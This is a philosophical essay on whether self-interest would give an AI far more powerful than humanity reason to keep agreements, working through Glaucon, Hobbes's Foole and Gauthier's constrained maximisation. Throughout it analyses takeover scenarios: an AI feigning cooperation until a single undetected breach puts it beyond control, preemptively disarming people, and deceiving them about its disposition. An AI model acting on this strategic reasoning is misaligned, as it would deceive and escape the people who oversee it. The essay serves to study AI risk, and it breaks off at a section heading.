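# Does self-interest give a vastly more powerful AI a reason to be moral?

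## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers have long asked whether someone who cares only about their own ends still has reason to keep promises and respect other people. Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and David Gauthier in the twentieth both answered yes, roughly because everyone needs other people's restraint and help. An artificial intelligence far more powerful than all of humanity might need neither, which makes it a hard case for arguments of this kind. Plato raised a version of this problem in Book II of *The Republic*, where Glaucon asks Socrates to defend justice without mentioning its rewards or the reputation it brings.

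Glaucon tells of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, who climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse he finds there. He later discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, and visible again when he turns it outwards. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He argues that the two would end up behaving alike, because anyone who could safely take other people's goods would do so.

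The story rests on a theory of where justice comes from. People would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they most fear being wronged with no means of hitting back. Most people can neither secure the first nor rule out the second, so they settle for laws and covenants under which nobody wrongs others or is wronged. Glaucon says that a man strong enough to refuse such an agreement "would be mad" to accept it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* treats the speech as perhaps the first statement of the social contract tradition's central idea. Glaucon does not believe the theory himself and wants to hear Socrates refute it. His brother Adeimantus then presses the point about strength by asking how anyone superior in mind, rank or wealth can be willing to honour justice. Plato's answer, in brief, is that justice is the good order of a person's own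 soul, so the just man is also the happy one.

The ring protects Gyges from punishment by making him invisible. A vastly stronger AI would not need to hide, because nobody could punish it even if it broke an agreement openly.

### Self-interest without a welfare

For an AI, self-interest is the fullest achievement of whatever the AI ultimately aims at, whether or not it has feelings or a welfare. This is broader than egoism as the philosopher G. E. Moore defined it, the doctrine that each of us ought to pursue our own greatest happiness. An AI may have no happiness to pursue. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, starts from Moore's definition and loosens it. His egoist maximises any value of his own, "perhaps his own happiness, perhaps not", and counts as an egoist because his interests have no necessary link with those of his fellows. A machine that aims only at paperclips fits that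 description.

A system can have an aim in this sense without having an inner life. Salib and Goldstein (2026), who argue in a law review for giving AIs legal rights, say a system has goals when its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. They add that having goals doesn't imply that the system is conscious or can feel pain.

This definition has consequences that the ordinary idea of selfishness does not suggest. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI may value its own survival only as a means to its goal. If a copy could carry on the work equally well, such an AI would lose nothing by switching itself off. The definition also makes it trivially true that an AI whose ultimate aim was human flourishing would serve its self-interest by treating humans well. Gauthier concedes that his definition is weak in this way, because it includes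 people whose interests are directed at others. Glaucon's question is difficult only for an AI whose ultimate aims leave out human beings.

The word "reason" also needs explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. The ends themselves need not be good. The entry's example is a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. If he forms that intention, his attitudes are coherent. Philosophers who think that only some ends are worth pursuing will deny that he ought to press the button, but they cannot fault his choice of means. Hobbes thought that reason only finds means to ends, and compared it to "Scouts, and Spies" that go looking for whatever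 a person desires. If he was right, an agent has reason to be moral only where morality serves its ends. People who argue from self-interest deliberately accept this restriction, because they want to show that morality benefits even an agent who recognises no other sort of reason.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in nearly the same sense, for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help with the final ones. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. A superintelligent system could in principle have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi.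 Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

This thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them, and Bostrom says explicitly that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choice might be hard in practice. He also doesn't need to deny that there are moral truths. Even if there are, and anyone who fully grasped them would want to act on them, an AI could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical lesson that successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that its final goals include human welfare or the objective moral good. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation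 of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence comes laden with values.

### Good conduct and good motives

Asking whether a powerful AI would "be moral" combines two questions: whether it would have a reason to act as morality requires, and whether it would act that way out of moral concern. Immanuel Kant illustrated the difference with a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price and never cheats an inexperienced customer. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* reprints the passage. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant does not take this as proof of honesty, because the shopkeeper's own advantage required it too.

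Kant says that the prudent merchant behaves this way "when there is much commerce", so his customers should care how he would behave when there is little, even if they may not care about his motives while the price is right. Bostrom describes a similar case, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but its behaviour would change instantly once it expected more digits from destroying them.

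Arguments from self-interest address how an agent acts, but not its motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* includes Anita Superson's criticism that Gauthier answers the sceptic who asks "why should I be moral?" but not the one who accepts that we should act morally and sees no need for a moral motive. Even a reason to act morally can be outweighed by a stronger reason. A builder has some reason to spare a tree that gives shade, but may still cut it down to make room for a house.

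"Treating the weak well" can also mean very different things, and an argument that secures one of them may do nothing for the others. Four levels are worth separating:

1. Leaving the weak alive. A farmer does this much for a dairy herd.
2. Keeping bargains with them. The stronger party does what it agreed to do, even if it dictated the terms.
3. Giving them fair terms. The bargain reflects something besides the difference in strength.
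4. Caring about them for their own sake. The stronger party would go on treating them well after it stopped paying.

Each of these is harder to justify by self-interest than the one before, though the later ones don't always require the earlier ones. People dote on dogs, for example, without having any bargain with them. Self-interest seems unable by definition to justify caring, because caring about someone for their own sake means having a final goal that includes them. But Bostrom points out that an agent can have instrumental reasons to change its own final goals. It might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change, so that they will trust it enough to deal with it. This helps only if the others have deals worth offering.

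### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

Much of the argument about self-interest and morality goes back to one small game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950; the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The entry also has a plainer story about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Say that each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both together at 3. With Bill's payoff first, the possible results are:

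| | Rose gives her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives his cap | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps his cap | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping his cap and 2 by giving it. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. So he does better by keeping whatever she does, and the same is true for her. Two instrumentally rational players therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting". They write T for the temptation payoff (3 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S leads to the same result. The players need not be selfish in the everyday sense, because the payoffs can measure progress towards any goal, such as making paperclips.

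Salib and Goldstein think that humans and AIs with conflicting goals are heading for this trap. Current law gives AIs neither protections nor powers. In their model, that makes conflict each side's best move whatever the other does, even though conflict leaves everyone worse off.

Repetition can change the answer. Suppose that after each exchange Bill and Rose will meet again with probability p (game theorists call p the "shadow of the future"), and that Rose will never give again once Bill has cheated her. If both always cooperate, Bill can expect 2 + 2p + 2p² + …, which equals 2/(1 − p). If he cheats at once, he gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating when p is 1/2 or more. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

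Rose could use a more forgiving strategy, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. Tit for Tat won the first of the tournaments that Robert Axelrod held between computer programs and wrote up in the early 1980s. It also won the second, against a field of sixty-three whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. But when researchers staged a close copy of Axelrod's tournament for the twentieth anniversary of his book, Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty. In theory, repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because steady cooperation is only one of many stable outcomes, and endless mutual defection is another. And if both players know which round is the last, the standard argument is that they will defect in it, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start.

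Reputation has a similar effect across many partners. If word gets round that Bill cheated Rose, everyone else may refuse to trade with him too, so even a single exchange with a stranger can affect all his future ones.

But repetition and reputation both sustain cooperation only because a defector stands to lose something valuable. If Rose is strong enough to take Bill's cap whenever she likes, she gets 3 whether he offers it or clings to it. Her payoff from mutual defection rises from 1 to 3, while an honest exchange gives her only 2, so she no longer faces a dilemma. The formula gives the same result. As P rises towards R, the threshold rises towards 1, and once P exceeds R, no future is long enough to make cooperation worthwhile for her. The AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model need only be "moderately powerful", and Salib and Goldstein's claim that conflict leaves everyone worse off depends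 on the AI having something to lose by it.

### What a weaker party can do

A weaker party may still be able to harm a stronger one, benefit it, or detect its intentions. Each argument from self-interest depends on at least one of these abilities. Hobbes's argument requires that people can kill one another, arguments from trade require that people have something to sell, and Gauthier's argument requires that agents can partly detect each other's intentions.

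Jan Narveson, a philosopher in the tradition of Hobbes, gives two familiar motives for accepting morality: other people can prey on us, and everyone stands to gain from working together. Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on it explains that a person must be able to contribute something, or at least threaten trouble, to be a party to the agreement, and that critics object that this may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to humans dealing with superintelligent agents. Deals between unlike parties generally work because both gain enough from them, and two countries with nuclear weapons have reason for restraint because each can destroy the other. The paper predicts that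 superintelligent agents would be immensely more powerful than humans and that the two would have no mutually beneficial relationship.

The need for detection is less obvious, and detection does little by itself. Knowing that a partner means to cheat rarely helps someone who can't refuse the deal or strike first. But without detection, the power to refuse is easy to get around, because the weaker party never learns when to use it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives two reasons why humans may find an advanced AI's goals hard to detect. Such systems are difficult to interpret even when nothing is obstructing the investigator, and one that aimed to disempower humans would have an incentive to conceal that aim.

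Gyges's ring let him escape detection and therefore punishment, but he still needed other people. He needed the queen's help to kill the king, and a kingdom without subjects would have been worth little to him. Whether a dominant AI would need people even to that extent is a much harder question.

Gauthier distinguishes strategic choice from parametric choice in his lecture. Suppose Jane wants to go to Ann's party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there. Their choices are strategic, because each has to predict what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same. If Brian's attendance depends only on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane's choice is parametric, because she is choosing against a fixed background. Gauthier argues against egoism in strategic choice but thinks it fully rational in parametric choice. In the extreme case,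 where humans could not hurt an AI, help it or see through it, they would be part of the fixed background to its choices, much as the pizza deliveries are for Jane.

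## Hobbes's argument from mutual danger

Hobbes starts from the opposite situation, in which everybody can hurt everybody else, in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 towards the end of the English civil wars. He says that people are roughly equal, meaning that no difference between them is large enough to make anyone safe. The weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate. He adds, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign of equal shares.

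In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes defines equals as people who can do equal things to each other. He holds that the greatest thing one person can do to another is to kill them, so people who can kill one another are equals, whatever their other differences.

Chapters 13 to 15 of *Leviathan* contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone can kill anyone else, by stealth or with the help of allies.
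2. People often want things that they cannot share, and nobody can be sure that others won't attack for gain, for safety or for reputation.
3. So nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", can stay safe for long by relying on himself.
4. Everyone wants to stay alive and to have the comforts that only peace allows.
5. So everyone has reason to seek peace when others will do the same, which means giving up the liberty to do whatever he likes to them.
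6. People make peace by covenant, and covenants are worth nothing unless the parties keep them.
7. So everyone has reason to keep his covenants, provided he has security that the other side will perform.

A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party performs later and the other must trust him until then. The proviso in step 7 matters a great deal to Hobbes because, where no power can make both parties keep their word, any reasonable suspicion makes a covenant based on mutual trust void, since whoever performs first puts himself at the other's mercy. Hobbes therefore wants a sovereign who can punish people for breaking their word.

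Peace doesn't follow directly from step 3, because Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way for a frightened person to protect himself is "anticipation", which means mastering everyone he can until nobody left is strong enough to endanger him. Peace becomes the better plan only because anticipation doesn't work among equals. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that victory cannot end a war between equals, and that it would be a miracle if even the strongest man in it died of old age. He also says that if all fear were removed, people would pursue dominion much more greedily than they would pursue society. As in Glaucon's speech, covenants are a second-best option for people who cannot win.

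The covenants need not be fair, either. A man who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it, and a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it. The argument is mainly about keeping bargains, the second of the four levels of treatment.

### The Foole's challenge

In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes imagines an objector he calls the "Foole" (an old spelling of "fool"). The Foole says there is no such thing as justice. He argues that everyone has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so it cannot be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. He accepts that people make covenants and call it injustice to break them, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is large enough to let a man disregard "the power of other men". His main example is winning a kingdom. An heir who kills his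 father for the crown may be unjust, but the Foole doesn't think he has acted against his own good.

Hobbes first narrows the question to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power will make him perform. The Foole asks why he should then keep his own side of the bargain.

Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so an act that foreseeably tends to a man's destruction is unreasonable even if luck turns it to his advantage. He argues that breaking a covenant is such an act. In a condition of war nobody can defend himself without confederates, and a man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his helpers can count only on his own "single power". A group united for defence will admit him or keep him only by mistake. He cannot reasonably rely on other people's mistakes for his safety, and he will die if the group throws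 him out.

Hobbes gives a separate argument against seizing a kingdom by rebellion. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to take the crown from him in the same way.

### Whether the reply covers secret breaches

An obvious objection is that some covenant-breakers are never caught. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Hobbes wrongly assumes that breaking the rules amounts to announcing it in public. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes’s Claim Against the “Fool”*, quotes the Hobbes scholar Gregory Kavka's version, that a breach accords with right reason if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain large enough. Suppose a breach brings a gain G and has a probability q of being discovered, which would bring a loss L. Breaking the covenant is then in one's interest whenever G is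 greater than q times L. L is enormous if exile means death, but a small enough q can still make the breach worthwhile.

Kinch Hoekstra defends Hobbes by arguing that his reply is mainly aimed at an "Explicit Foole", who says openly that he will break his word when it suits him. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes’s Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, describes a further type in Hoekstra's account, the "Flagrant Foole", whose injustice is so blatant that it amounts to a declaration. Such injustice does most damage when the offender is powerful, because it encourages other people to break their contracts too. If Hoekstra is right, Hobbes's reply mostly does not address someone who cheats carefully and silently.

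Peter Hayes answered that the silent fool is the only one worth arguing against. Robson agrees that the covert case is the important one, because declaring oneself a cheat is plainly imprudent. Springborg disagrees with Hoekstra on other grounds. Hobbes's fool speaks first "in his heart" and only sometimes aloud, and the Latin *Leviathan* calls him *insipiens*, a madman. She takes the fool for a rebel or tyrant who ruins himself and his people.

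Hobbes's wording gives some support to each side. He starts with a man who "declares" his view, then moves to one who breaks a covenant "and consequently declareth" it, as though the two were the same. But he also discusses a man who goes on living in society through other people's errors, which must mean they have failed to find him out. So Hobbes had probably thought of the successful secret cheat, and his answer was that nobody can plan on being one. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* (1981) similarly reads him as arguing that the cheat cuts himself off from confederates and implicitly claims an infallibility that nobody can achieve.

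That answer is more convincing against a habit of cheating than against a single act. *Philosophy 433*, a University of Michigan course handout, says that the value of a good reputation strengthens the case for keeping covenants, but that Hobbes does not assume it is always decisive. Robson asks instead whether it is reasonable to adopt a policy of breaking covenants whenever that seems to pay. The risks add up. If each secret breach has a 1% chance of discovery, someone who commits a hundred has a 63% chance of getting caught at least once. Robson adds that cheats also suffer guilt, and that losing this guilt makes things worse because they then cheat more often. Still, he concedes that a man with three months to live who can cheat once without detection does not look foolish.

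Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, says the reply seems wrong as it stands. He would read it as an incomplete claim that it is sometimes prudent to stop oneself from being fully prudent later. Gauthier defends a more developed idea of this sort. Readers are unlikely to settle what Hobbes meant, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reports no general consensus even on the content of his moral theory.

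### Testing the premises on a stronger party

An AI could be stronger than any one human without being stronger than all humans together. Hobbes's first premise still holds for such an AI, because he never assumed that the weak could beat the strong one on one. The AI might outwit anyone it met but still run on computers that a few hundred people, working together, could switch off.

Even so, the AI would be in a better position than the strong man. Hobbes expects the weak to combine because they are all in the same danger. A clever AI could try to stop them from combining by promising safety to only some of them, or by hiding the danger from all of them until it was too late to act.

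If an AI is stronger than all humans together, and hides or defends itself well enough that stealth attacks would fail too, the first premise is false of it. Step 3 then also fails with respect to humans, because the AI can make itself safe from them by its own strength. The second premise may still hold, since even an AI that cared nothing for reputation could want the same land and energy that people want. But because the two sides are unequal, this competition would give humans a reason to fear the AI without giving the AI a reason to make peace.

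Hobbes thought that people in the state of nature usually don't know who is stronger. Without a common power, he says, "the inequality of power is not discerned, but by the event of battle". This ignorance ought to make even a strong person cautious, since finding out could be fatal. An AI that could accurately predict the outcome of a conflict would need less caution. If it wrongly predicted that it would win, it would still be in danger but would see no reason beforehand to be cautious.

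The fourth premise, that everyone wants to stay alive, applies well enough to an AI that would fail at its goal if it lost a war. Copies of the AI matter more to Hobbes's argument. He stresses that the human body is brittle and that all its strength and wisdom perish with it, but a program with copies elsewhere would survive the destruction of one computer.

In step 5, each person gives up some liberty because the others give up theirs. For Hobbes, laying down a right means standing out of someone else's way, so people who could never obstruct the AI have nothing of this kind to offer. Hobbes thought covenants with animals were impossible because animals don't understand speech. Humans and an AI could understand each other well enough to bargain, but humans would have no threat to withdraw as their part of the exchange. Whether they could offer goods or services instead is a separate question.

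His case for equal terms has the same weakness. The ninth law of nature, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals. Hobbes adds that this holds even if nature made people unequal, because those who think themselves equal will refuse peace on any other terms. Refusing is a good bargaining move for people who can inflict heavy losses in a war, but it would gain them nothing from an opponent that could win with little loss.

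That leaves Hobbes's reply to the Foole, which depends on the need for confederates. An AI might use copies of itself as confederates, since they would share its goals and would not mind how it treated humans. This assumes the copies stay loyal, and rival AIs could still check it. Detection matters less once the AI no longer needs human allies. Before then, an AI that could predict what people would notice might reasonably count on their errors, which Hobbes says a man cannot reasonably do. There is also no good reason to assume that the AI would feel guilt.

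The AI would also need to cheat only once if that breach put it beyond human power, so it would never face the accumulating risk that makes habitual cheating foolish. The Foole's own example, breaking faith to gain a kingdom, is a single breach of this kind. Hobbes answers that the rebel can't expect to succeed and that success would teach others to copy him. A sufficiently capable AI could expect to succeed, and its example wouldn't endanger it if nobody else could follow it. Until it reached that position, it would have a Hobbesian reason to keep its word, but also a reason to work towards being able to break it safely.

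Hobbes's remarks about kings suggest that the argument weakens gradually as a party becomes harder to hurt. Hobbes says that sovereigns are always in the posture of gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But because they protect their subjects' industry, this posture doesn't cause the misery that individuals suffer without government. A kingdom can survive alone for much longer than a man, so it needs a superior power to keep the peace less urgently.

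### What Hobbes says about irresistible power

Hobbes discusses the extreme case himself in chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*. He argues that God has the right to rule people because of his "irresistible power", not because he created them and they owe him gratitude. The same power gives God the right to make people suffer, even when they haven't sinned. When Job protests that he has done nothing to deserve his afflictions, God asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes reads this reply as an argument from power that doesn't deny Job's innocence.

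He then applies the same reasoning to a human being. By nature everyone had a right to everything, including a right to reign over everyone else. Because none of them could enforce that right, people laid it aside and set up a sovereign by common consent. If there had been a "man of power irresistible", Hobbes says, there would have been "no reason" why he should not have used that power to rule and defend both himself and them, "according to his own discretion". Hobbes counts a man's power as irresistible if all the others could not resist it even with their forces joined, and a man with that much power would need no covenant with anyone.

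For Hobbes, a right is a liberty to do something or leave it undone, while a law or obligation binds a person to one of the two. The irresistible man's right therefore means only that he never acquired a reason to give up a liberty that everyone else had to give up for their own safety. Hobbes is not claiming that the man deserves to rule or would rule well. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes says that the weak still have reason to honour the more powerful, in hope of benefit, from fear of harm, or in thanks for good received. The powerful have no comparable reason to honour the weak.

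In this passage, the irresistible man defends the others as well as ruling them, so Hobbes isn't predicting slaughter. But he leaves that protection to the man's discretion and gives no argument that he must provide it. A human despot would want people to grow his food and fight in his army, but an AI might not. Hobbes gives harsher advice in *De Cive*, where he says that nothing is more absurd than to release a weak person already in your power and so make him a strong enemy. An AI that followed this advice might let humans live, but it would not let them recover the means to resist.

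Hobbes limited his argument to people who are in danger from each other, so a vastly superior AI is not a counterexample to it. Hume later set a similar limit on justice.

### How much vulnerability would be enough

Hobbes's argument requires that the AI be vulnerable to humans. One could reply that only God is irresistible. Any real AI would run on physical machines, make some mistakes and have some enemies, so perhaps it would always have a little of Hobbes's reason for peace. That may be true, but most kinds of vulnerability, such as to asteroids or failing hardware, wouldn't give an AI a reason to keep its promises to people. Fear of a stronger agent that it hadn't yet seen might, but that would be a different argument.

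Vulnerability to humans can even give the AI a reason to attack them. If people could destroy it next year but not today, it would have a reason to attack today, which is Hobbes's "anticipation" again. The AI has reason to hold back only if humans could still hurt it after it attacked, as a country with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can still hit back after a surprise attack.

Hobbes says how large the penalty must be when a sovereign enforces covenants: the punishment has to be greater than the benefit people expect from the breach. A simple model applies the same idea to an AI without a sovereign. Suppose that complete control is worth 1 to the AI, destruction is worth 0, and an undisturbed peace with humans is worth s. If it attacks, humans destroy it with probability r. If it keeps the peace, they destroy it anyway with probability d, perhaps because they are afraid of it too.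 Peace is then at least as good as attack when s(1 − d) ≥ 1 − r. The last column shows the smallest value of r that satisfies this:

| Value of peace (s) | Risk during peace (d) | Chance of defeating an attack that humans need (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 10% | about 11% |

The third row is the most hopeful for humans. If the AI loses very little by leaving people alone, even a 1% chance of losing a war would be enough to deter it. An AI with access to resources far beyond the Earth might well be in that position. But mutual fear quickly weakens this deterrent, as the last row shows. As s approaches 1, the condition becomes r ≥ d, so humans would have to be at least as dangerous to an AI that attacked them as to one that left them in peace.

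The model also leaves out a third option: the AI could disarm people without killing them and then rule them as it pleases, like the man of irresistible power in chapter 31. If that were safer than open war and better for the AI than an equal peace, a slightly vulnerable AI would have reason to choose it. The AI might also wait. If r is 20% this year and the AI expects r to be close to zero in ten years, it can keep every covenant in the meantime and lose very little by the delay.

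## Gauthier's argument that a cooperative disposition pays

An AI that keeps every agreement while it waits for a safe chance to break one is what Gauthier calls a "straightforward maximiser" in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Such an agent judges each choice by its likely effects on the agent's own ends, taking reputation into account, and breaks an agreement whenever that would serve those ends better than keeping it. Gauthier argues that this policy is bad for the agent, because people avoid making agreements with someone they expect to cheat, and the agent therefore misses bargains that would have served its ends.

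Gauthier thinks that a self-interested agent would do better as a constrained maximiser. According to Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, a constrained maximiser is ready to join any arrangement that she would find beneficial and not unfair if everyone followed it, and she joins when she expects to gain from the actual arrangement. If she thinks a partner will cheat, she looks after her own interests as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier also wants her to turn down unfair bargains, because someone who accepts anything better than nothing is easy to exploit.

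Most of the time the two kinds of agent behave alike, since a far-sighted straightforward maximiser also protects its reputation. They differ when reputation no longer matters. Suppose Rose has already handed over her red cap and Bill will never see her again. He gets 3 if he keeps his own cap and 2 if he gives it up. If he is a constrained maximiser, he gives it up. Gauthier insisted that this was a real sacrifice. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) quotes his denial that constrained maximisation was "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

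Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes this as a moral answer to Hobbes's Foole, whereas Hobbes's own answer was political. Hobbes relied on a sovereign to punish people who broke their agreements. Gauthier hoped that people could work out for themselves that becoming trustworthy is in their interest, and would then stay trustworthy without enforcement. If he is right, even an AI that no sovereign could punish might have reason to become trustworthy.

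### The translucency condition

In an earlier version of the argument, Gauthier wrote as though people could see each other's dispositions perfectly. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out this assumption, and according to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier introduced translucency in response. A translucent person's disposition is partly visible, so others can judge it with reasonable accuracy but will make some mistakes. How accurate they have to be depends on what is at stake and on how many honest people there are.

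Suppose that people meet in pairs, once each, and that each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a cooperative partner pays 1 and the victim gets 0. Mutual cooperation pays c to each, and if neither cooperates each gets n, where 1 > c > n > 0. Three further numbers describe the population:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and so cooperate.
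- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for an honest partner and loses out to it.

In every other case the two fail to cooperate and get n each.

A constrained maximiser meets another of her own kind with probability r. They cooperate with probability p, so on average she gets n + p(c − n) from these meetings. With probability 1 − r she meets a straightforward maximiser, who fools her with probability q and leaves her with 0. Otherwise she gets n. Her overall expectation is therefore

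n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward maximiser gets n from others like itself. When it meets a constrained maximiser it gets 1 with probability q and n otherwise, so its overall expectation is

n + rq(1 − n).

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger than the second. Removing n from both sides and dividing by rq(c − n) gives

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating, both measured relative to what the agent would get without a deal. The second term reflects the risk of meeting cheats, and it shrinks as honest people become more common.

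If n = 1/3, c = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1. The cooperative disposition then has the advantage only if two constrained maximisers are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a straightforward maximiser is to fool one of them. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, both kinds of agent expect the same payoff, about 0.43. If constrained maximisers get better at spotting straightforward ones and q drops to 0.2, they expect 0.45 and the straightforward maximisers expect 0.40.

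With the same payoffs, the threshold works out as 1 + 1/r:

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q, if honest people always recognise each other |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 1% | 101 | 1% |

So a few honest people among many cheats need to be extremely good judges of character, while people in a mostly honest society can be fooled fairly often and still benefit from being honest. Gauthier concludes that it is also rational to get better at spotting dispositions. This seems right for constrained maximisers, though straightforward maximisers have just as much reason to get better at hiding theirs.

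Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation, then objects that it may apply only to a single actor entering a population of rule-followers who are not rational actors. This is because the derivation treats r as fixed while the agent decides. The limitation is serious if Gauthier is advising everybody at once. It matters less for an AI arriving among billions of people whose habits are already fairly settled, although those people might well change their habits after some experience with AIs.

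### A party that deceives well

The right-hand side of the condition is always greater than 1. Exploiting someone brings a larger gain than cooperating with them, so (1 − n)/(c − n) is greater than 1 on its own, and the other term can't be negative. The left-hand side is p/q, where p is a probability and so can't be greater than 1. As q approaches 1, meaning that cheats almost always pass for honest people, p/q falls to 1 or less, and it is better to be a cheat however high p is.

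Applying this to an AI requires one change, because q does two jobs in the derivation. It is the chance that an honest agent falls for a cheat, and also the chance that the same agent, if it became a cheat, would get away with it. That is a fair simplification among people with similar skills. But an AI might be very good at deceiving people and also very hard for them to deceive. So let a be the chance that a dishonest AI could fool an honest human, and let b be the chance that a dishonest human could fool an honest AI. Constraint then pays for the AI when

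p(c − n) > a(1 − n) + (1 − r)bn/r.

If the AI can always tell who is honest, b is 0 and the last term vanishes. The condition becomes p/a > (1 − n)/(c − n), so with the payoffs above the ratio must exceed 2 instead of 3. The share of honest people no longer matters, because dishonest ones can't exploit the AI. An AI's insight into people therefore makes honesty safer for it, but its skill at deceiving them makes honesty less worthwhile. With these payoffs, an AI that could fool more than half of honest people would do better to cheat, even if people always recognised an honest AI.

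These payoffs also somewhat favor Gauthier's argument. Suppose that one successful deception would put the AI permanently beyond human control, and that the AI values this a hundred times as much as an honest deal, with both measured from n. The required ratio is then above 100, so constraint pays only if a dishonest AI would fool people less than 1% of the time. The required ratio also rises when the AI can do nearly as well alone. With c still at 2/3, raising n from 1/3 to 0.6 raises the required ratio from 2 to 6.

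Davis describes a "momentary straightforward maximiser", an agent much like the patient AI. It behaves like a constrained maximiser for a whole lifetime and cheats only when there will be no further consequences. Davis tests it on a prisoner's dilemma with jail terms. Two prisoners who both keep quiet get 4 years each, and two who both confess get 16. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20 years. In a population with equal numbers of the three types of maximiser, constrained maximisers serve 13.3 years on average, straightforward ones 16, and momentary ones 10.7.

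This objection is good if people can judge dispositions only from past conduct, because the momentary cheat has a spotless record. But Gauthier's condition concerns dispositions, and people sometimes reveal theirs in other ways, such as through facial expressions or unguarded remarks. It is hard to say how much an AI would reveal about its disposition, but it would be unwise to count on involuntary signs like blushing.

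Gauthier might accept most of this. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes him as saying that morals arise from "the rational agreement of equals" and that justice is the virtue suited to cooperation among "equally rational persons". Gauthier means equals in reasoning, whereas Hobbes meant people who could kill one another. An AI that reasoned far better than people would therefore be outside the case Gauthier had in mind, even if people could still destroy it.

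### What inspection and refusal would change

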